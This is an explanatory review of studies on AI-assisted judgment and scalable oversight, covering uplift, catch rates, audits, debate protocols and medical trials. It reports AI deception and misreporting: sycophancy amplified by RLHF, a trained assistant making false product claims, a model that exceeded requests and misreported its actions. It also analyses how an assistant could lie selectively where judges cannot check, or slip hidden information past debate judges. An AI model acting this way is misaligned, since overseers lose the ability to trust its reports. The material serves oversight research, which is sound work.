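# Human accuracy and assistant honesty: what studies of AI-assisted judgment measure

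## Two questions about an AI that helps people judge

In AI-assisted judgment, a person answers a question with advice from an AI system and keeps the final say. For example, a doctor may read a chatbot's suggested diagnosis before settling on one, or a fact-checker may look at evidence that an AI system has gathered. Researchers usually study this by giving people questions with known answers, letting only some of the people consult the AI system, and comparing the scores. The person who gives the final answer is the *judge*, and the AI system that gives advice is the *assistant*. In some experiments, a weaker AI model takes the person's place as judge.

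Such experiments can address two questions, which are easy to confuse. The accuracy question is whether judges get more answers right with the assistant than without it. The honesty question is whether judges would reject a lying assistant's answers often enough to give it a reason to be honest. A hospital choosing diagnostic software mostly cares about accuracy. Honesty is a separate problem in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend, because there the assistant may benefit from a wrong verdict.

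### Three settings

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 101 radiologists in the United States assessed 20 patient cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. One group worked without AI. Three other groups saw advice from OpenAI's GPT-4, each in a different format, and the researchers left GPT-4's mistakes in place. Radiologists who read step-by-step reasoning toward a single diagnosis scored 12.2 percentage points higher than the group without AI. They gave the same diagnosis as GPT-4 in 91% to 94% of assessments where GPT-4 was right, and in 30% of those where it was wrong. The 30% figure is based on only four patient cases, because GPT-4 got 80% of the cases right in this format.

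*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports a Google DeepMind study of fact-checking. Paid online participants rated the factual accuracy of sentences written by Google's Gemini chatbot. Working alone, they matched the reference label 75.1% of the time. An AI fact-checker with a search engine matched it 87.7% of the time. The researchers then showed participants parts of the fact-checker's output for the examples on which it was least confident. Search results and quoted evidence raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% on the examples that the fact-checker had judged correctly. On those it had judged wrongly, accuracy went from 61.5% to 64.0%, which was not a significant change.

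A third setting is rating AI output. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), human labelers looked for errors in summaries, some with the help of critiques from a language model. Labelers with critiques found about 50% more flaws than those without. Some summaries were deliberately misleading, and labelers with critiques also found the intended flaws in those 50% more often.

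The deception in that last result was in the summaries, and the assistant's critiques pointed out what was wrong with them. Comparing labelers with and without an honest critic cannot show whether they would have noticed a critic that covered up flaws.

### Why alignment needs both answers

Developers train AI systems on human ratings, so a rater's mistake can affect how a system behaves. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, a *reward model* learns to predict which response they will prefer, and further training pushes the chatbot toward responses that the reward model scores highly. The contractors who reviewed answers alongside an AI critic in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) came from the same pool that OpenAI used for training ChatGPT. If such raters misjudge a response, the training rewards whatever misled them. One reason Jain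 and colleagues give for helping raters is that unreliable feedback risks rewarding behavior that only appears to be good.

Random mistakes may partly cancel out over many ratings, but a bias that raters share does not. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) studied sycophancy, a model's tendency to endorse a user's false belief. They proved that training increases sycophancy when agreeing responses are overrepresented among the highest-reward responses the model would have given before that training. They traced this bias in the reward to raters who favor agreement. Training can therefore turn a mild preference in the ratings into a stronger tendency in the model.

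An AI system that people rate can also gain by misleading them about facts. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, tested this with a simulated shopping assistant built on the small language model Llama-3-8b. The assistant advised users on products whose features they could not see. When it had no information about whether the cheapest product had the feature the user wanted, it claimed that the product did in 20.9% of cases before it was trained for user satisfaction and in 84.5% afterward. When it had information that the feature was missing, false claims rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. The researchers also estimated the model's internal beliefs from the probabilities it gave to possible answers. They concluded that its claims had stopped following its beliefs, although it had not become much more confused about the truth.

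Deception is also a concern for the largest developers. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model. According to IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026), the model sometimes went further in tests than users had asked, and its reports of its own actions were not always accurate.

*Scalable oversight* is the search for methods that let people supervise AI systems more capable than they are. Many of its proposals have an AI assistant help the human judge, and that assistant is also a trained model. If its own reward depends on whether the judge accepts its answers, every false answer the judge accepts trains it to give more false answers. An honest assistant could greatly improve the judge's accuracy today while the training procedure gives the next version a strong incentive to lie.

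In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) distinguish two aims that people have for scalable oversight. One is a training method that makes honesty the model's best policy. The other is a way to detect false or harmful output from a model in use. The aims are connected, since lying benefits an assistant less when judges are likely to reject its lies, but both differ from making the judge more accurate.

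### Four measures

*Uplift* is the judge's accuracy with the assistant minus their accuracy without it. It answers the accuracy question directly. A judge who goes from 60% to 75% correct has an uplift of 15 percentage points, and a judge who does worse with the assistant has a negative uplift.

The *catch rate* is the share of false advice that the judge rejects, for whatever reason. Rejecting a false answer out of stubbornness counts the same as rejecting it after finding the flaw.

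The catch rate alone is a poor measure of the rewards for honesty, because a judge who rejects all advice catches every lie. The *truth advantage* corrects for this by measuring how much more often the judge accepts the assistant's answer when it is true than when it is false. It is zero for a judge who rejects everything and for one who accepts everything. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) use the term in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, a set of experiments in which a language model argued for whichever answer the researchers had assigned to it.

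*Incentive compatibility*, a term from economics, is a property of the whole procedure. A procedure is incentive-compatible when the assistant can't score higher by being dishonest than by being honest, counting any rewards and penalties the procedure attaches to its answers. Sudhir and colleagues propose a related measure, the *agent score difference*, which compares the assistant's score when it argues for the true answer with its score when it argues for the false one.

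Incentive compatibility requires that no dishonest strategy do better than honesty, and a high average truth advantage doesn't guarantee this. Suppose judges accept true answers 52 points more often than false ones on average. The truth advantage could be 60 points on nine tenths of the questions and minus 20 points on the remaining tenth. An assistant that can tell which questions fall in that tenth would win more acceptances by lying on them and telling the truth on the rest. A large average truth advantage is therefore evidence that honesty usually wins more acceptances, but it does not establish incentive compatibility.

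### What an accuracy figure is made of

Uplift and the truth advantage come apart because assisted accuracy mixes two situations: the judge has received right advice, or the judge has received wrong advice. Let *q* be the share of questions on which the advice is right, *a* the judge's accuracy after right advice, and *c* the judge's accuracy after wrong advice. Then

assisted accuracy = *q*·*a* + (1 − *q*)·*c*

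This is only a weighted average, and it holds for any study of this kind. In the fact-checking experiment, the AI fact-checker was right on 60.5% of the low-confidence examples. Participants who saw its evidence scored 79.3% on those and 64.0% on the rest, and 0.605 × 0.793 + 0.395 × 0.640 gives 0.733, the 73.3% overall accuracy that Jain and colleagues report for that group. (These participants saw search results and quotations without the fact-checker's verdict, so "right advice" here means evidence that the fact-checker itself had read correctly.)

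On a question with two options, *c* is also the catch rate, because rejecting the false answer leaves only the true one. This fails for open questions. A radiologist who rejects GPT-4's wrong diagnosis may write down a different wrong one, so the catch rate can be well above *c*. The rest of the arithmetic here assumes two options. The judge then accepts true advice with frequency *a* and false advice with frequency 1 − *c*, so the truth advantage is *a* − (1 − *c*), or *a* + *c* − 1.

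If a judge simply copies the assistant, *a* is 1, *c* is 0, and assisted accuracy equals *q*. If the assistant is better than the judge, the uplift is positive and may be very large, but the truth advantage is zero. Sudhir and colleagues call this procedure OpenTrust, in which the assistant chooses its own answer and the judge always believes it. When they let Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, choose which answer to argue for on a sample of school mathematics problems, it chose the correct one more than 90% of the time. OpenTrust would therefore score very well on accuracy, even though it provides no oversight.

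The same thing can happen with real judges. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026), clinicians could name up to three diagnoses for each kidney case. They included the right one 37.2% of the time without AI and 57.5% of the time with suggestions from GPT-5, an uplift of about 20 points. GPT-5 alone scored 77.1%. If the clinicians had copied its suggestions without reading the case, their uplift would have been about twice as large, but they would have had no protection against false suggestions.

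### A large uplift with little protection

Most judges fall somewhere between copying the assistant's answers and ignoring them. For example, a judge might answer 70% of two-option questions correctly when working alone, and have an assistant that is right 90% of the time. With the assistant, this judge is correct 95% of the time after right advice and 30% after wrong advice.

assisted accuracy = 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.855 + 0.030 = 0.885

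The uplift is 18.5 points, a success by the standards of any of the studies above, but this judge accepts 70% of the false advice. Because false advice is rare, accepting it lowers overall accuracy by only seven points, and the gains elsewhere outweigh that loss.

If *q* falls while *a* and *c* stay fixed, the uplift shrinks. It reaches zero when assisted accuracy equals 0.70, which happens at *q* = (0.70 − 0.30) / (0.95 − 0.30), or about 0.62. Below that, the judge would do better alone. If the assistant always lies, *q* is zero and the judge's accuracy is 0.30, which is 40 percentage points lower than working alone and worse than tossing a coin.

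The truth advantage in this example is 95 − 70 = 25 points, so an assistant whose only goal is acceptance still does somewhat better by telling the truth. Whether that advantage is enough to keep it honest depends on what else it could gain from a successful lie.

An accuracy of 0.885 could also come from a much more careful judge. With *a* at 0.90 and *c* at 0.75, the same assistant produces 0.810 + 0.075 = 0.885. That judge catches three quarters of the false advice and has a truth advantage of 65 points. Reporting only accuracy with and without the assistant does not distinguish these two judges, even though they would perform very differently with an assistant that lies.

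*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment meant to inform oversight, with questions that included tests of whether people can spot deception. On the items where the AI model was least confident, showing participants its two most likely answers, with explanations, raised human accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the AI's suggestions were correct, but there was no significant gain where the AI was wrong. The researchers concluded that people had mainly adopted good suggestions and had not become better at overriding bad ones.

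The example simplifies by holding *a* and *c* fixed while *q* falls. Studies usually measure *c* on questions that the assistant got wrong by accident, and those may be hard for people too. In the fact-checking data, unassisted participants scored 71.3% on the examples that the AI got right and only 61.5% on those it got wrong. A lying assistant could also give false answers to easy questions, where judges may catch more of them. Or it could choose the falsehoods that are easiest to defend, and judges would catch fewer. Judges may also change how they use the advice if they learn that it is bad. The 0.30 in the example assumes that none of this happens, and a study has to test lies directly to find out how far off that figure is.

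### No uplift and strong protection

In the opposite, less intuitive case, the judge answers 78% of the questions correctly without help, and the assistant is right only half the time. The judge scores 72% after right advice and 80% after wrong advice.

assisted accuracy = 0.50 × 0.72 + 0.50 × 0.80 = 0.36 + 0.40 = 0.76

The uplift is −2 points, so this assistant is not worth buying. Even if it were always right, this judge would score 72%, six points lower than when working alone, because the judge distrusts it and rejects 28% of its good advice.

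The judge accepts the assistant's answer 72% of the time when it is true and 20% of the time when it is false. This truth advantage of 52 points is more than double that of the trusting judge in the first example. If training rewards the assistant when the judge accepts its answer, the assistant does far better by being truthful, even though its truthfulness doesn't help the judge.

An accuracy figure reveals the truth advantage in only one design, where the advice is right exactly half the time. Assisted accuracy on two-option questions is then (*a* + *c*)/2, which equals one half plus half the truth advantage. Here that is 0.50 + 0.26 = 0.76. The uplift is negative only because the judge does better alone, and the judge's skill without the assistant doesn't affect whether the assistant gains more from true answers or from false ones. When *q* is 0.90, as in the first example, accuracy after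 wrong advice has only a tenth of the weight in the overall score.

### What "caught" can mean

Researchers often write that people "catch" an AI system's mistakes or its lies, and the word covers at least three different events.

In the weakest sense, a judge catches an AI mistake by rejecting the wrong answer. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), a study of people checking legal requirements with an AI assistant, users "do catch the majority of AI mistakes" in this sense, because they did not follow most of the incorrect recommendations. The catch rate defined above measures only these rejections. It doesn't measure what the judge thinks of the assistant afterward, and it counts a rejection as a full catch even when the judge would never have considered the wrong answer anyway.

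A judge may also recognize that the assistant is unreliable overall, yet reject few of its answers. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, undergraduates discussed science and reasoning questions with GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, and learned the correct answer after each conversation. One group had an assistant that argued for the wrong answer in all four opening conversations. In an exit survey, this group rated how often the assistant was wrong at 5.6 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.0 in the group whose assistant had been right all four times. Even so, the assistant with the bad record talked 61% of them out of their own answer to a question they had felt unsure about in the fifth and last conversation.

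Finally, a judge may recognize that the assistant is dishonest, meaning it gave a false answer on purpose or on instruction. Jones and colleagues asked about this separately. Participants with the always-wrong assistant rated the likelihood of honest error at 5.7 and of deliberate misleading at 5.9. The researchers had told the model to argue for false answers, and it could have answered correctly if asked. The participants knew that something was wrong with the advice but could not tell whether the assistant was mistaken or dishonest.

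These events affect the assistant's incentives differently. When someone rejects an answer, the assistant loses one acceptance. If it gets a reputation for unreliability, people may also reject its later answers, including true ones. A penalty aimed at lying requires someone to recognize the lie as a lie, and judging by that survey, people who relied on their impressions would punish honest mistakes about as often as lies.

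## When honesty is an assistant's best policy, in theory

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that looks for rules under which people with private information do best by revealing it. Auctions are the standard example. If the winner of a sealed-bid auction pays their own bid, everyone has a reason to bid less than the item is worth to them. If the winner pays the second-highest bid instead, a bidder's own bid affects whether they win but not the price they pay. Nobody can then do better than bidding what the item is worth to them, which makes the second-price auction incentive-compatible.

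Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, apply this approach to AI agents whose preferences and abilities the designer does not know. They call a mechanism incentive-compatible if the agent does best by reporting honestly and then acting as instructed. An assistant that only advises a judge has no instructions to carry out, so the mechanism only has to make honest reporting the assistant's best choice.

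In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) say that training "incentivizes" a behavior when it makes that behavior more likely. An assistant can have an incentive in this sense without thinking about rewards.

### When a lie pays

As before, *a* is how often the judge accepts true answers, and *c* is the catch rate. Let V(true) and V(false) be the value to the assistant of having a true or a false answer accepted, and let P be the penalty for a rejected lie. A true answer earns *a*·V(true) on average. A lie earns V(false) when the judge accepts it and costs P when the judge rejects it. Honesty is the best policy if

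*a*·V(true) ≥ (1 − *c*)·V(false) − *c*·P

If both kinds of accepted answer are worth the same and there is no penalty, this reduces to *a* ≥ 1 − *c*, which means the truth advantage must not be negative. But a successful lie may be worth more than a successful true answer. For example, a coding assistant that falsely claims to have finished a program may get the same approval as one that did finish it, with much less work.

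The trusting judge in the earlier example had *a* = 0.95 and *c* = 0.30. If V(true) is 1 and V(false) is 1.5, honesty has an expected value of 0.95, and lying has an expected value of 0.70 × 1.5 − 0.30·P, or 1.05 − 0.30·P. Lying therefore has the higher expected value unless P is at least one third, even though this judge has a truth advantage of 25 points.

No catch rate below 100% is enough by itself to make honesty the assistant's best policy. Without penalties, a judge with *a* = 0.95 must catch 37% of lies if a successful lie is worth 1.5 times as much as a successful true answer, 90.5% if it is worth 10 times as much, and 99.05% if it is worth 100 times as much. A study of judges can measure *a* and *c*, but not what the assistant would gain from a lie.

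The inequality also assumes that only lies incur the penalty. A judge who cannot tell lies from honest mistakes, or who rejects a true answer by accident, will penalize honest assistants too. If every rejected answer costs P, honesty pays when

(*a* + *c* − 1)·P ≥ (1 − *c*)·V(false) − *a*·V(true)

The factor in front of P is the truth advantage. In the example it is 0.25, so the penalty has to rise from one third to 0.4. If the truth advantage is zero, no penalty of this kind can help, because the judge penalizes true and false answers equally often.

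### Random review

Penalties can work without relying on the judge if someone picks a few of the accepted answers at random and investigates them thoroughly. Agarwal and colleagues take this logic from the economist Gary Becker, who argued in 1968 that a rational offender weighs the gain from a crime against the chance of detection and the severity of the punishment.

Suppose experts review 5% of the answers that the trusting judge accepts, and always find the truth. The assistant earns nothing for a lie they find and is fined. With the same values as before and no other penalty, honesty is the assistant's best policy once the fine reaches about 1.4 times the value of an accepted true answer. If the experts review only 1%, the fine must be about 12.8 times that value. Large fines are easier to impose on AI systems than on people because, as Bergemann and colleagues point out, rewards for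 AI agents can be unlimited and need not cost any money. The main expense is finding out the truth about the sampled answers, which may be impossible for some questions.

If the reviewer is also an AI system that responds to rewards, larger penalties for lying also reduce auditing. Agarwal and colleagues model an assistant that gains something from misleading and an auditor that loses some reward with each audit. When the assistant is almost always honest, audits rarely catch anything, so the auditor stops, and the assistant again gains from lying. If the penalty is large enough to deter lying under constant auditing, the model's only equilibrium has both sides randomizing. The audit rate in that equilibrium equals the gain from misleading divided by the difference between the assistant's rewards for passing and failing an audit. Doubling that difference halves the audit rate but leaves the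 assistant's rate of honesty the same, because that rate depends only on the auditor's rewards. Agarwal and colleagues therefore adjust the rewards throughout training. A designer who can commit to a fixed review rate avoids the problem.

### The selective liar

The calculations so far use a single catch rate for all questions. Suppose instead that judges catch 95% of lies on the 80% of questions they can check well, but only 5% of lies on the other 20%. The average catch rate is 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.77. With *a* at 0.95 and a successful lie worth 1.5, an assistant that lies on every question earns 0.23 × 1.5 = 0.345 per question, far less than the 0.95 it would earn by being honest. Judged by its average catch rate, this procedure needs no penalties.

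An assistant that lies only on the hard-to-check questions earns 0.95 × 1.5 = 1.425 on each of them and 0.95 on each of the others, an average of 1.045. That is more than it would earn by being honest, and the judge catches only 5% of its lies. For honesty to earn at least as much on the hard-to-check questions, the penalty for a rejected lie would have to be at least 9.5. Randomly reviewing 5% of accepted answers, with a penalty of at least 8.5 for each lie found, would also work, but only if the experts can settle the hard-to-check questions.

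Training can teach an assistant to lie selectively by trial and error, without the assistant planning to. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) similarly argues that when AI systems do safety research, optimization concentrates their mistakes where human reviewers are least likely to catch them.

### Cheap talk and checkable evidence

How much a judge can learn from an adviser with different interests depends on whether the judge can check the advice. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel studied advice that the judge cannot check. Economists call such advice *cheap talk*, because saying something false carries no greater penalty than saying something true.

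Suppose an adviser knows the right amount for a client to spend on a repair, while the client knows only that it is equally likely to be anything from zero to $1 million. The adviser wants the client to spend $100,000 more than the right amount. If the client believed exact figures, the adviser would overstate every one of them, so the client can't believe exact figures. But the client can believe an adviser who says only "low" when the right amount is below $300,000 and "high" when it is above. The client then spends the midpoint of the range, which is $150,000 for "low" and $650,000 for "high". If the right amount is exactly $300,000, the adviser wants the client to spend $400,000, which is equally far from both midpoints. The adviser therefore prefers the client's response to "low" when the right amount is below $300,000 and the response to "high" when it is above, and has no reason to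 lie. If the adviser wants the client to overspend by $250,000 or more, no message can give the client any information about the right amount.

On many oversight questions, a judge who has only the assistant's word learns nothing. For example, an assistant that wants a program approved whether or not it works will always say that it works.

Evidence changes this if the assistant can't fake it. Bergemann and colleagues model certificates that an agent can withhold but not counterfeit. For example, an AI system can deliberately fail a test it could pass, but it can't pass a test beyond its abilities. In one of their examples, a designer uses such tests to decide which actions to allow. If more capable systems are also less biased, the designer does as well as if she knew each system's abilities and bias from the start. If more capable systems are more biased, the evidence is just as hard to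 fake, but testing is useless because the agent doesn't benefit from showing it. The best the designer can do then is offer every system the same permissions.

### The argument for debate

A second AI system can give a human judge evidence that the first might withhold. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018). Two equally capable AI systems give opposing answers to a question and take turns making short statements. The judge then picks the winner. Only the winner is rewarded, so each debater gains by exposing the other's mistakes. A debater with a false answer has to defend every part of its argument, while its opponent can choose where to attack and needs to find only one flaw. The dispute narrows until it reaches a claim the judge can check.

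For example, an honest debater and a liar may disagree about the total of a million receipts when the judge has time to look at only one. Each debater states a subtotal for each half of the receipts. Since their totals differ, they must disagree about at least one half. They split that half and continue in the same way. After 20 rounds they disagree about a single receipt, and the judge looks at it. The honest debater's figures were right at every stage, so the liar loses.

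Irving and colleagues proved a general version of this for perfect debaters. A judge who is limited to efficient computation and hears one untrusted adviser can settle problems in the class NP, whose "yes" answers have short proofs. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a limited amount of memory and any amount of time. Mathematicians believe PSPACE is much larger than NP.

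Debate raises the catch rate in the payoff inequality because the opponent leads the judge to the flaw. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) build on this in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* to argue that a system that does well in debate training is mostly honest. The proof covers ideal debaters and a judge who never errs on the final claim. Experiments have given mixed results on whether lies are also harder to defend than to refute in front of real people.

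### Obfuscated arguments

Beth Barnes and Christiano raised a serious objection in 2020. A dishonest debater may be able to build an argument with a flaw that nobody can find, including the debater.

Suppose this debater claims that a 600-digit number is prime and splits the claim into a million smaller ones, each stating that the number has no factor in a particular range. Standard tests can quickly show that the number is not prime without finding a factor. The honest debater therefore knows that at least one of the million claims is false, but identifying it would mean finding a factor, which is much harder. If the honest debater challenges a range at random, the claim about it will almost certainly be true, and the liar will win. The honest debater could point to the primality test instead, but most hard questions have no such shortcut. The judge also cannot just trust a debater who says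 that there is an error somewhere, because a dishonest debater could say the same about a sound argument.

The 2018 proof avoids this problem by giving the debaters unlimited computing power, enough to search every range. Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras removed that assumption in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023). Their protocol covers questions that someone could answer by following a long written procedure that sometimes calls for human judgment. One debater goes through the procedure and reports the probability of each outcome at every step. The opponent can challenge any step, and the judge then tests only that step by sampling it repeatedly.

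The honest debater only has to carry out the procedure, and the number of samples the judge needs doesn't grow with the procedure's length. But in the version in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026), the proof uses more than ten million samples for one disputed step. The debaters must also be able to work through the whole procedure. If they split a question into claims that neither of them can settle, the obfuscation problem returns.

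*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) addresses that case by giving the debaters different roles. The *prover* splits a claim into smaller ones, and the *estimator* gives a probability for each. The prover then disputes one estimate as too high or too low, and the debate moves on to that claim. The estimator no longer needs to find the range with the factor. It can give every range a tiny chance of containing a factor, and a prover who doesn't know where the factor is can't tell which estimate is wrong.

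This also makes things harder for honest provers, who can count on winning only if their argument is *stable*, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims would not change the conclusion. One way to make an argument stable is to support each claim with several independent pieces of evidence and take a majority vote, but the judge cannot verify that the evidence is independent. Brown-Cohen and colleagues listed this gap as an open problem, and the forum post *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, whose author does not work on debate, later formalized it.

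### When judges make systematic errors

All these protocols end with a human judging a small question. Repeating the question can average out random errors, but not errors that people make consistently.

Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, considers human judges who are wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions, when no one knows which ones. In his modified debate, Alice defends a claim and Bob attacks it. Bob may overrule the human answers to up to a fraction ε of all questions, and he chooses which. If both play perfectly, Alice wins only if her argument would survive any errors within that limit. This makes some true claims impossible to defend. A commenter on the post worried that Bob could overrule just the few answers that matter to the question at hand.

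The protocol also depends on which questions the fraction refers to. People might be wrong on only 1% of the questions they normally face, but trained debaters could steer almost every dispute into that 1%. The judge would then be wrong nearly all the time, even though the assumption about ordinary questions held. Irving notes that researchers can observe which questions trained debaters lead to, but they would still have to assume that people answer those questions well, or find a way to test it.

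One proposed remedy is a jury. Voudouris (2026), in the talk *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, argued that juries help when jurors' errors are relatively uncorrelated but can amplify a bias that jurors share. For example, if each of 11 jurors independently has a 30% chance of being wrong, the majority is wrong about 8% of the time. But if a question exploits a shared bias and each juror has a 60% chance of being wrong, the majority is wrong about 75% of the time, which is worse than a single juror.

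Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, saw the same problem in panels of AI judges. When most copies of a model shared a false belief, majority voting preserved the error and larger panels did not help. People have exploitable biases too. In an experiment with 369 human judges, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, found that rhetorical techniques shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points toward the side using them. The experiment included only debates in which the techniques had swayed at least one AI judge, so the effect might be smaller in other debates.

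### True evidence that gives a slanted picture

Even a debater who always defends the right answer can choose which evidence to show. In an example from Holland and colleagues, a debater correctly shows that a bridge is unsafe, but chooses evidence that also suggests neglected maintenance as the cause. The judge reaches the right verdict and may also form a view on who is to blame, which nobody debated.

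Holland and colleagues' mathematical result covers a simpler form of this problem. In doubly-efficient debate, a debater can signal a hidden fact by shifting each reported probability slightly up or down. If the shifts are small enough, the opponent can't win by challenging any one of them, and the debater's chance of winning barely changes, but the information in the transcript builds up over many steps. As a partial fix, Holland and colleagues let the opponent challenge the average shift over a series of steps. An honest debater defending a true claim then wins at least 60% of the time, while a debater whose shifts are large enough for this check to detect wins less than 1% of the time.

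The proof shows that a transcript can carry hidden information, which is weaker than showing that a judge will form a false belief. But the catch rate doesn't measure this hidden information, because it counts only false answers. An assistant that gives only true answers could still mislead people through its choice of evidence.

### Checks that people carry out wrongly

Besides being systematically biased, judges can make slips when they carry out a check. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) include these slips in their calculations in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*. In their model, a single AI system defends a claim and a person runs a series of small checks, rejecting the claim as soon as one fails.

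For each check, let *f* be the highest chance that a false claim passes when the person carries out the check correctly, and let *e* be the lowest chance that the person does so. In the worst case, a false claim always passes when the person makes a mistake, so it passes one check with probability at most 1 − *e*(1 − *f*). This bound holds whatever the AI system says, even if it adapts to earlier checks. Over several checks, the bounds multiply.

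One of their examples is an AI system that claims a conference schedule has no conflicts. The organizer picks requirements at random and compares each with the original records. If one of 100 requirements fails, each random check has a 1% chance of finding it. An organizer who never makes a mistake needs 299 checks to bring the chance of accepting the bad schedule below 5%.

An organizer who carries out 95% of checks correctly needs only slightly more checks, 314, but every slip could also lead to the rejection of a good schedule. In the model, the guaranteed chance of accepting a good schedule after 314 checks is about one in ten million. The actual chance may be much higher, since a slip doesn't always cause a rejection.

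Small checks work better when each has a good chance of exposing an error. Zhang and colleagues compare two ways to verify the product of two matrices, aiming to accept a false result at most 5% of the time and a true one at least 90% of the time. Multiplying the matrices again would be a perfect test if people made no mistakes. At the error rate they assume for this long calculation, the upper bound on the chance of accepting a false result is 6.2%, above the 5% target. Five short randomized tests, each of which exposes a wrong product at least half the time, lower that bound to 3.3% and still accept a true result at least 91% of the time. This advantage depends on their assumptions about mental effort, since the long calculation also meets both targets if they halve its assumed difficulty.

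### What experiments have to supply

Designers can choose the penalties and the review rate. They may know how much reward an assistant gets for a successful lie in training, but not everything else it could gain from one. Most of the other quantities are facts about judges, and theory is only a guide to using them.

| Quantity | What the theory uses it for | How an experiment could measure it |
|---|---|---|
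| Acceptance of true answers and catch rate, for each kind of question | Comparing the payoffs of honesty and lying | Give judges true answers and deliberate lies, and let the assistant choose where to lie |
| Share of questions that people get wrong (ε) | Debate that tolerates judge errors | Compare judges' answers with reliable ones on the questions that trained debaters steer toward |
| Correlation between judges' errors | Deciding whether a jury helps | Ask several people to judge the same misleading arguments separately |
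| Chance that a person carries out a check correctly (*e*) | Calculating how many checks are enough | Watch people check claims that an AI system has written to mislead them |

The task itself sometimes determines the chance that a false claim passes a correct check (*f*), as it does with random checks of a schedule. Zhang and colleagues tested their approach only with AI models in both roles, so they did not measure *e* for people.

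The error rate ε may be the hardest to measure. A commenter asked Irving how anyone could measure it on questions without known answers. The reply was that larger teams with more expertise and time could sometimes produce better answers for comparison. The other suggestion was to raise the assumed ε until the protocol stopped making useful progress, then lower it a little. That would show how much error the protocol can tolerate, but not how often people are wrong.

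## Medical trials of people with and without an AI assistant

In the standard medical trial of an AI assistant, researchers randomly assign clinicians to work with or without the assistant and give both groups the same cases. Clinicians without the assistant can usually still consult search engines and medical reference sites. Graders then score the answers without knowing which group they came from. The researchers don't alter the assistant's advice, so it makes its usual mistakes at its usual rate.

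The right way to measure uplift is to randomly assign clinicians to work with or without the assistant and leave its advice unaltered. Random assignment leaves only chance differences in skill between the groups, so a large gap in their scores most likely comes from the assistant. Leaving the advice unaltered keeps *q*, the share of advice that is right, close to what clinicians would get from the same assistant on similar cases. If researchers replaced half of the advice with errors, they would measure the uplift from a much worse assistant.

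Comparing the same people before and after they see the advice is a weaker test. In the kidney trial by Bentegeac and colleagues, clinicians in the AI group first answered alone and then saw GPT-5's suggestions. Their accuracy rose 32 points from 25.4%, but the gain over the separate group without AI was only 20 points. Clinicians who know help is coming may put less effort into their first answer.

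### Results from five trials

An early trial found that access to GPT-4 made almost no difference to doctors' scores. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 US doctors an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual resources. Graders scored both the diagnosis and the reasoning, including the evidence for and against each possibility and the proposed next steps. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, and the confidence interval for the difference ran from −4 to 8 percentage points. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

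GPT-4 alone did far better than these doctors, but access to it barely helped them. Prompting may partly explain this. The researchers had refined the prompt for the GPT-4-only runs, while the doctors wrote their own without training. Nine of the 25 doctors with GPT-4 had used such a model at most once before.

*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reused the earlier trial's cases and scoring with 70 doctors and a customized GPT-4 that made its own assessment, compared it with the doctor's, and commented on where they disagreed. Doctors scored 85% if they saw the AI's opinion first and 82% if they answered first, compared with 75% without AI. The 75% comes from the first answers of doctors who were about to see the AI's opinion, so it could be too low for the same reason as in the kidney trial. But it is close to the 74% in the earlier trial, so a large distortion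 is less likely.

The AI's second opinions were less independent than the researchers intended. They had told it to analyze each case before considering the doctor's answers. But in a sample of cases where it had received those answers, its own list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when it had not received them.

O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues (2026), in *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, used the records of 107 patients from Stanford's center for inherited heart disease. Two general cardiologists from a pool of nine assessed each patient, one alone and one with AMIE, an experimental medical system from Google. Specialists who did not know which assessment was which found clinically significant errors in 24.3% of the unassisted assessments and 13.1% of the assisted ones. They preferred the assisted assessment for 46.7% of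 patients and the unassisted one for 32.7%. These results are expert opinions about the quality of the assessments, since there is no definitive answer to check a management plan against. The specialists worked at the center where the team had developed AMIE's prompts.

The largest gain was among beginners. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues (2026) gave 68 German medical students three written cases. Students with GPT-4o listed the right diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for students without it. But the students with GPT-4o answered each case twice and took 505 seconds on average, compared with 287 for the others, so some of the 45-point gain may come from taking a second look.

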